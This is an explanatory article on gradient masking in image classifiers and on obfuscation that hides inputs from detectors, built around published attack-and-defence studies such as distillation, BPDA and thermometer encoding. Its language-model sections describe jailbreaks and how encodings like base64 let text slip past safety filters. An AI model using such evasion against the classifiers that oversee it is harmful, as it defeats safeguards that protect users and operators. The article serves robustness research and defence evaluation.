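# Gradient masking, and whether encoding or obfuscation hides adversarial inputs from detectors

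## What are adversarial inputs, gradients and detectors, and who hides what from whom?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The attacks relevant here happen after training, when somebody gives the system an input designed to make it err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these evasion attacks and dates the earliest known work on them to 1988. By 2004 researchers had shown that such attacks worked against spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker could compute them for neural networks by following gradients, and much of the work since has used images.

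A defense may hide a model's useful gradients from an attacker, and an attacker may disguise an input so that a filter lets it through.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and pick the highest. The computation depends on weights, which are numbers set during training.

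The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input with a known label. It is close to zero when the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to the correct label, and it grows as that probability falls. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise it.

The gradient shows which changes to make. It is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, such as a pixel, showing how much the loss changes when that part changes a little. If a pixel's number is positive, slightly increasing that pixel's value raises the loss. Developers already compute gradients in training, so anyone who has the model can get them with little computation.

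An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A limit is needed because an attacker with complete freedom could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. For images, a common rule lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a budget of 0.031 for many of its tests. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, that is about 8 of 256 brightness levels, too little for a viewer to notice.

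Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its stated goal. Either figure can be interpreted only if the attack is known, because a weak attack yields a high robust accuracy on any model.

### One gradient step, worked through

The simplest way to use a gradient is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It looks only at whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, and moves each part of the input by the full budget in that direction:

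x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

For example, a classifier takes an input made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes a score z = 3x₁ − 2x₂. It answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The probability it gives to A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In this example, the input is (0.5, 0.6) and the right label is A.

- The score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier answers A, with a probability of 57%. The loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is 0.55.
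- The gradient of the loss is −0.43 × (3, −2), or about (−1.28, +0.85). Lowering x₁ raises the loss, and so does raising x₂.
- With a budget of ε = 0.1, the step leads to (0.4, 0.7).
- The new score is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. The probability of A drops to 45%, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier answers B.

The attack succeeded because of its direction, since other moves of the same size fail. Raising both inputs by 0.1 gives a score of 0.4, lowering both gives 0.2, and raising x₁ while lowering x₂ gives 0.8, all of which are still classified as A. With two inputs, an attacker without the gradient could find the one harmful combination in at most four tries. A small image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, far too many to try, so a defence that removes the gradient can look very strong.

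The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 3 + 2. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn, although no single input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this accumulation of small changes was the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25, which is a large change but leaves the digits readable to people. Random noise does far less harm because its upward and downward effects on the score mostly cancel.

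For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget increases the loss more than this step. A neural network is not linear, so the gradient at the starting point describes the loss only nearby. Iterative attacks therefore take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which assumes that following the gradient helps to find adversarial examples. They also used PGD for defence, by training networks on the adversarial examples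 it found, which is called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their best network kept a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest attack they tried.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers have this much access, but researchers assume it to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and a grey-box attacker has more access than that but less than full access.

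Black-box attackers have two main ways to work without access to the model's gradient. They can estimate it by sending the model many slightly different inputs and measuring how its confidence scores change. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also use another model's gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to attack digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. They sent images to each service, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96% of these examples and Google's 89%, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

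The trick depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer a partial explanation in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. The boundaries that different models draw between labels lie close together, so a change that pushes an input across one boundary often pushes it across the other. They also describe cases in which transfer fails.

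An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has fixed the defence, using everything known about that defence. Athalye and colleagues regard attempting one as a necessary part of any proposal for a defence. This is reasonable because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests.

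### Detectors and their mistakes

A defender can use a detector instead of making the model itself robust. A detector is a program that decides whether to flag an input or an output. Some detectors look for signs of tampering in an image. Others, including the filters around language models, look for forbidden content.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives counts for a language-model filter on 635 test prompts of the kind it was built for:

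| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 397 prompts that break the rules | 391 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) |
| 238 harmless prompts | 1 (false positive) | 237 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 1 of 238, or 0.42%. Because that figure rests on a single flag, the true rate could be several times higher. The filter missed 1.5% of the violations.

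These rates come from a test in which more than half of the prompts broke the rules, a far larger share than in real traffic. If one message in a thousand broke the rules, then out of a million messages the same filter would catch about 985 of the 1,000 bad ones and flag about 4,200 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. A detection rate is therefore close to worthless without a false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack.

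Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which to act. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this choice as a "safety margin". It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the classifiers would block more harmless requests.

### Language models and the filters around them

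A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount, as they could by making a pixel slightly brighter. Gradients still exist inside the model, but a step along them seldom lands on real text. A limit on changes in brightness also has no obvious counterpart for text, and the usual requirement is instead that the change preserve the text's meaning.

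Perplexity, which is also calculated from the token probabilities, measures how unlikely a text is under the model. For a text of n tokens, it is the inverse of the n-th root of the product of their probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, the cube root is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the last probability were 1/8000 instead, the perplexity would be 40. Ordinary prose scores low and a string of random characters scores high, so a defender can use perplexity as a crude detector. Because perplexity measures only how unusual a text is, this detector can miss a harmful request in plain English and flag a harmless line of computer code.

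Developers protect language models in layers. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past such restrictions through the prompt. Detectors add another layer outside the model. Anthropic describes its own as smaller AI systems that check for forbidden requests and harmful outputs, and tells its customers that a block may come before the model replies or partway through an answer. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are combining safeguards in this way so that the failure of one does less damage.

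A detector placed before the model checks the request, and one placed after it checks the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a system that checks the answer together with the request, since some answers seem harmless on their own. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor had a refusal rate of 0.38%. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, these figures are close to the false positive rates.

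### Two directions of hiding

Papernot and colleagues coined the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Such a defence hides the gradients that an attacker would normally use to find adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. The masking is often unintentional. Athalye and colleagues found that some designers had broken the gradient by accident and then mistaken the failure of gradient attacks for robustness. They use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that results from a defence's design.

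With encoding, the attacker does the hiding, rewriting a text in other symbols to get it past a detector, by a rule that anyone can reverse. In base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, "good morning" becomes "Z29vZCBtb3JuaW5n". A filter that searches for the word "morning" finds nothing, but a language model that can read base64 recovers the greeting. Encoding is one kind of obfuscation, which is any rewriting that keeps the usable meaning but changes the form that a detector reads. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the weights. NIST lists encodings among manual attack methods, separately from those that rely on optimisation.

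Gradient masking is easy to confuse with hiding content from a detector, because researchers use the same words for both. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated" to describe the gradients of a defended model, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for the disguised answers that attackers coax from a model. "Encoding" is also used in both senses. In thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, the defender turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and this masks gradients. The two ideas can also overlap in practice. Most detectors are classifiers, so an attacker with access to one may follow its gradients, and the detector may mask them.

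Success at one kind of hiding is therefore no evidence about the other. A filter may miss or decode base64 whether or not the model's gradients are masked. But the same test applies to both kinds, which is whether the hiding still works against an opponent who knows about it. For gradient masking, that opponent is an attacker who knows how the defence works and looks for adversarial examples another way. For encoding, it is a defender who expects disguised text and tries to decode it, or to judge what the model does with it.

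## How does gradient masking work, and does it stop an attacker?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using a nearest-neighbour classifier as their example. Such a classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar image in its training set. A slight change to one pixel rarely changes which training image is most similar, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Researchers had still managed to fool such classifiers before then, by building a smoothed version whose output changes gradually with the input, following its gradients to an adversarial example, and giving that example to the original.

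Masking in general leaves the adversarial examples in place, so an attacker who finds them another way can carry out the same attack. It protects a model only to the extent that other ways of finding them are hard to discover, and in most of the cases that researchers have examined closely, they were not hard to discover.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016 defensive distillation was one of the two defences with the best test results. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted it from distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Distillation compresses a neural network by training a smaller one to copy the probabilities it assigns. They kept both networks the same size because they wanted robustness, not compression.

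The last layer of a classifier computes one number for every label, the label's logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature, T, which divides the logits first:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T pulls the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

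1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large gradients make attacks easy, because a small change to the image causes a large change in the output. The derivative of the softmax contains a factor of 1/T, so for given logits a high temperature T makes the network less sensitive. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they noted that this step needed further analysis.

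Their tests seemed to confirm it. They took 100 images each from a handwritten digit dataset and CIFAR-10, and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong labels by changing at most 112 parts of the image. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts without the defence, 24.67% at a temperature of 5, and 0.45% at a temperature of 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

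Distillation shrank the gradients much further than a smoother classifier would explain. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 7,908 after distillation at a temperature of 100. A classifier has to switch labels somewhere between two images it labels differently, so if the gradient is almost zero at the images themselves, the output must change abruptly somewhere else.

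The cause is saturation. In the worked example of the previous section, the gradient was −0.43 × (3, −2), and 0.43 was the probability that the classifier gave to the wrong label. With two labels, this factor depends only on the gap between their logits:

| Gap between the logits | Probability of the right label | Factor in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 after rounding |

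In the last row, a computer using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the factor, which is 1 minus the probability, becomes zero. This happens once the gap passes about 17. The fast gradient sign method could work with even a tiny gradient, but zero has no sign, so the method leaves the input unchanged.

Distillation produces such gaps because the network learns larger logits to compensate for the temperature. At a temperature of 20, a gap of 100 counts as a gap of 5 during training, so the gradient is still large enough to learn from. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the gap counts as the full 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) in digit classifiers averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled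 at a temperature of 100.

Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. A distilled network therefore gives every image the same label at a temperature of 1 as at 100, and has the same adversarial examples at both. Only the gradients differ, so an attacker can restore them without changing the defence. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient, and made two other small changes to the earlier attack. The modified attack made the network output their chosen label on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. They noted that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it suggests that the defence has little if any benefit.

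The two researchers then wrote an attack that bypasses the softmax altogether. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they compared seven quantities that an attacker could try to minimise, and the usual loss gave the worst results. On an undefended digit network, it was about half a million times flatter around the original image than at the nearest adversarial example. They settled on a quantity made from the logits:

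f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other label − logit of the target label, −κ)

The attack succeeds when f falls to zero or below. The number κ sets how confidently the network should make the mistake. Until the attack reaches its goal, f falls by 1 whenever the gap shrinks by 1, whether the gap is 5 or 500, so saturation has no effect. With this objective, the attack succeeded in every attempt on distilled networks, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

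Switching to the logits would not have been enough by itself, because one version of the older attack already used them and still failed on distilled networks. That version gave equal weight to every label's logit, including those of labels the network had no chance of choosing, so it could reject a useful change because one of those irrelevant logits had also risen. Distillation enlarged the changes in irrelevant logits along with all the others. The new objective compares the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other labels.

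*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also repeats the experiment at different temperatures. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, temperature had no visible relation to how much the image had to change (a correlation of −0.05). Distillation itself may have had a small effect. The average change needed, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits. The researchers fairly called the added value marginal, since the defence stopped none of the new attack's attempts.

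Two of the inventors of defensive distillation acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could by then evade it, and proposed a variant to address the failures.

Saturation can also appear in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data that often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. In two of the networks the gradients were zero, which the researchers traced to limited floating-point precision. A tester who stopped there would have reported these undefended models as robust. A modified loss based on differences between logits solved the problem.

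### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker needs access to the model to divide its logits by T, but the substitute attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* needs only the labels the model returns. Those labels are the same whether or not the model's gradients are usable.

This is the attack that fooled the digit classifiers at Amazon and Google. It needs only a few images to start with, for instance ten of each digit, because the attacker uses the substitute to generate more. For every image x, the attacker adds a new one:

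new image = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave)

Here λ is the size of the step. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output is changing, where the target's labels are most useful for training it. The attacker gets labels for these images, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. When Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues chose points with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

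The copy does not have to be very good. After ten rounds, substitutes for several kinds of classifier, though not decision trees, agreed with their targets on 77% to 83% of test images. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made on its substitute.

The researchers then tested the attack on digit classifiers distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it on the distilled network but succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on the substitute. Their explanation is that distillation flattens the target near its training images, while the substitute was not distilled and has ordinary gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the fast gradient sign method still failed after the logits were divided by T, and could not explain why. The substitute's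 success shows that adversarial examples nevertheless existed within reach of a single gradient step.

Adversarial examples can transfer without a substitute trained on the target's answers. In the same study, the researchers made examples on an ordinary digit-recognition network and tested them on a distilled one. Examples that only just fooled the first network often failed on the second, so the researchers raised κ to produce more confident mistakes. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks once κ reached 20. A distilled target required a κ of 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

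The substitute attack also exposed masking in adversarial training. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives results for digit classifiers that learned from fast-gradient-sign examples at one budget and then faced the same method at another. The percentages below are attack success rates:

| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Computed on the target itself | Transferred from a substitute |
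|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first row, an attacker with the model's weights does almost four times worse than an attacker without them. Having the weights can't be a real disadvantage, since the attacker could ignore them and use a substitute model too. The 10.12% therefore measures how badly the gradient misdirects the attack, and a tester who looked only at that figure would think the model far more robust than it is. Training at 0.3 closes most of the gap, and under the larger attack the attacker with the weights does better again, as expected. The researchers concluded that training a model to resist only very small changes masks its gradients, while training it to resist larger ones gives real protection.

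However, every attack in the table takes a single gradient step, which is also how the defenders made their training examples. The 1.31% shows that the model withstood this kind of attack, but it does not measure how the model would perform against an iterative one.

### Shattered gradients

Distilled networks mask their gradients because of what they learn in training. By 2018 iterative attacks had become the standard test, and many new defences seemed to withstand them because part of their design broke the gradient. Athalye and colleagues sorted these obfuscated gradients into three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) and found a countermeasure for each.

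A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation without a usable slope. Many defences process the image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Suppose g rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 then has no effect on the output, because both values become 0.7, so the gradient is zero.

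The weakness of such a defence is that g must leave the picture recognisable, so g(x) has to stay close to x. An attacker can therefore pretend, for the purpose of computing the gradient, that g did nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Athalye and colleagues named the general method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which runs from output to input. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the operation that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it leads to an adversarial example. When the researchers used the approximation on the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless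 against another.

They tried BPDA on a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and "quilting", which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. The designers had reported that the strongest of these kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack treated each transformation as if it did nothing on the backward pass and averaged over any randomness, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

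The same technique can also provide evidence that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker computed gradients through it, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA. Two others, which reconstruct the image with more realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy. For one of these two, attacks with the true gradients were usually the best available or close to it, so its gradients were not heavily masked. At a large budget of 16/255, however, gradients from a stand-in network sometimes worked better. Processing an image before classifying it can therefore mask gradients or add some real robustness, and it is not possible to tell which from the design alone.

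### Stochastic gradients

A defence can also make its choices at random each time it runs. The attacker then gets a different gradient at every attempt, and any one of them may point the wrong way for the next run. The countermeasure is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation of the input, then the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of k runs gives an estimate of it:

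gradient of E[f(t(x))] = E[gradient of f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ gradient of f(tᵢ(x))

E is the average over all the random choices. Athalye and colleagues took this technique, expectation over transformation, from earlier work on physical adversarial objects. A modest k can be enough. Suppose that a pixel's gradient is +1 on average, but the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run then gives the right sign 63% of the time, and the average of ten runs gives it 85% of the time. An iterative attack can tolerate errors at that rate because it takes many steps.

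Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons in every layer, was a defence of this type. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single random run. Attackers who averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to correct for the defence dividing by numbers close to zero, which made the gradient explode.

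Another defence resized each image to a random size and padded it with a random border. When its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can sample from the set instead of going through all of it. Athalye and colleagues sampled new random sizes and borders at each step and cut accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

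### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long loop before they classify, feeding the result of each round into the next. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor for every round. After 50 rounds, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵ if each factor is 0.5 and about 10¹⁵ if each is 2, and a gradient that small or that large doesn't help an attacker.

The remedy is a change of variables. Suppose the loop g turns any image into a cleaned-up one. The attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs are already clean, so that g would leave them alone:

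x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

Then f(g(h(z))) is the same as f(h(z)). The loop has dropped out, and the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients.

For Defense-GAN, a natural choice of h is its generator, G, a network that turns random numbers z into a picture resembling the training data. To classify an image, the defence searches for the closest picture G can produce and classifies that instead. When the designers computed gradients through the search, their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. Athalye and colleagues instead looked for a z whose picture G(z) was both close to the original digit and misclassified, and they succeeded on every attempt. The average change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defence.

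Adversarial examples exist even among the pictures that Defense-GAN regards as clean, which defeats the idea behind it. A perfect search would leave such a picture, G(z), unchanged, but the actual search is imperfect and often ends at a different picture, which undoes the attack. BPDA succeeded against the actual program 45% of the time, leaving an accuracy of 55%, the highest among the seven defences that depended on obfuscated gradients. The remaining protection comes from errors in the search, so a better search would remove it.

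PixelDefend follows the same plan with a different image model, adjusting the input towards something more probable before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack on the whole system impractical, because gradients vanish in the adjustment loop and the computation is expensive. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the loop by treating it as the identity on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. Changing variables is the textbook answer to this kind of masking, but the practical attacks on both defences used BPDA.

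### Nine defences from one conference

All of these defences come from one case study, in which Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. The table gives the accuracy that the designers reported under attack, where available, and the accuracy under the new attacks.

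| Defence | Kind of masking | Images and budget | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, 0.005* | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% |
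| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST digits, 0.005* | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The starred budgets limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image, and the others limit the change to any one pixel. Claims and re-tests do not always use the same budget. The 60% figure for input transformations is for a budget of 0.01 on a related scale, and the 95% figure for Defense-GAN is for an attack with no limit on the change. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a way of detecting adversarial images, and its designers did not propose it as a defence.

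Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and Defense-GAN in part, even though the designers had argued that their defences would withstand adaptive attacks. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample and do not show how common masking is elsewhere.

The attacks in these studies were fast enough that masking did not make them impractical. The search for adversarial pictures in Defense-GAN's generator took 50,000 steps for each digit and finished in under a minute, and none of the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* needed more than a few minutes per image. Athalye and colleagues also reject the idea that a defence is more robust because it takes longer to break. They regard two defences that fail equally often as equally robust, even if one takes a second to break and the other ten.

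The two defences that held up both use adversarial training. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done the worst possible within the budget:

choose the weights that minimise the average of [the largest loss at x + δ, over all changes δ within ε]

Projected gradient descent approximately solves the inner part. Adversarial training therefore gains nothing from a broken gradient, which would leave the defender without good training examples. It can still mask gradients if the training attack is too weak, as happened with the digit classifiers trained at 0.15. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of this in the version by Mądry and colleagues. Their attacks sometimes succeeded but did not push accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

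At 47% accuracy, the model still misclassifies more than half of the test images after a change too slight for a viewer to notice. Adversarial training was also hard to apply at the time to a dataset as large as ImageNet, and training against one measure of change gives only limited protection against others. New defences still build on it, and their designers now check for masking themselves. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, adds a new component to an adversarially trained network and tests it with up to 200 attack steps and budgets of up to 64/255 to confirm that accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger.

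### Thermometer encoding

The first defence in the table hides gradients by encoding the input. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from the theory of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly. They wanted to break that linearity before the image reached the network, so they replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, the first entry is 1 if the value is above 0.1, the second if it is above 0.2, and so on:

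| Brightness | Code |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1111110000 |
| 0.69 | 1111110000 |
| 0.71 | 1111111000 |

Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the network's input unchanged, but raising it from 0.69 to 0.71 flips the seventh entry from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where the code jumps and has no slope. An attacker who computes the gradient with respect to the brightness gets a list of zeros.

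Adversarial examples still exist within the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.031, the attacker can push a pixel across any threshold within 0.031 of its brightness. If brightness values were spread evenly, 56% of pixels would be that close to a threshold. Each crossing changes an entry of the code by 1, even if the brightness changes by only 0.02. The encoding thus removes the information about which pixels to change, but the attacker can still change the code for most of them.

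The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not run on such a network, so they wrote their own attack for the encoded inputs, called logit-space projected gradient ascent, and used it for testing and adversarial training. Buckman and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%. But they also found that adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker without access to the network therefore did better than one with full access, which is a typical sign of masking.

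Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, using the real code on the forward pass and replacing each entry's sudden step with a ramp on the backward pass. The ramp stays at zero while the pixel is darker than the threshold, then rises steadily with brightness. (The paper also states that rounding the ramp down gives back the code. This is wrong, because the ramp stays below 1 for practically every pixel and would round to zero, but the attack needs only the slope.) For a pixel at 0.66, the ramp gives a slope of 1 to the six entries that are already on and a slope of 0 to the other four. These slopes only crudely predict what will happen when the seventh entry flips, but the attacker can use them to find out whether the network responds to more or less brightness in that pixel, which the true gradient conceals.

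A network with the encoding but no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under the designers' attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget, which is no better than an ordinary network. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own.

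Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack the designers used in training, which was too weak to find the most damaging examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

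## How can hidden gradients be told apart from real robustness?

When a gradient attack fails, either the model has no adversarial examples within the budget or the attack missed them. The robust accuracy looks the same in both cases. In most of the examples so far, researchers found out which was true by building a better attack. A tester who doesn't have one yet can look for results that a working attack could not produce.

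### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four results that suggest hidden gradients. The first is a one-step attack that fools the model more often than an iterative one. With access to the weights, an iterative attack can take the same first step and then continue, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small move helps, although better points lie further away.

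A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is also a sign of hidden gradients, because an attacker with the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. This happened with the substitute attack on adversarially trained digit classifiers and with the transferred images that fooled thermometer encoding.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one that the model labels differently. The true robust accuracy of any useful classifier is therefore 0% in this setting. If some images are still classified correctly, the attack has missed changes that would have fooled the model.

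Finally, random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. This is a weak attack. If adversarial examples fill one millionth of the permitted region, 100,000 points have only about a one in ten chance of hitting one. If random search still succeeds where a gradient attack failed, the gradients are probably misleading.

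Testers often look for a related sign, accuracy that rises with the attack's budget. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack can't do worse with it.

All these signs indicate that the attack failed, either because of masking or because of a bug in the tester's code. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the robustness is real. Athalye and colleagues found at least one of the four in every masking defence they knew of, but warned that the list might not cover all cases. Mądry and colleagues had run all four tests on their version of adversarial training, which is one reason to trust its more modest accuracy.

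### Comparing the gradient with a measured slope

A tester can also check the gradient directly, by moving the input a little and measuring how the loss changes. For an input x, a direction v of length 1 and a small step η, the two quantities to compare are:

computed slope = v · (gradient of the loss at x)

measured slope = [loss(x + ηv) − loss(x − ηv)] / 2η

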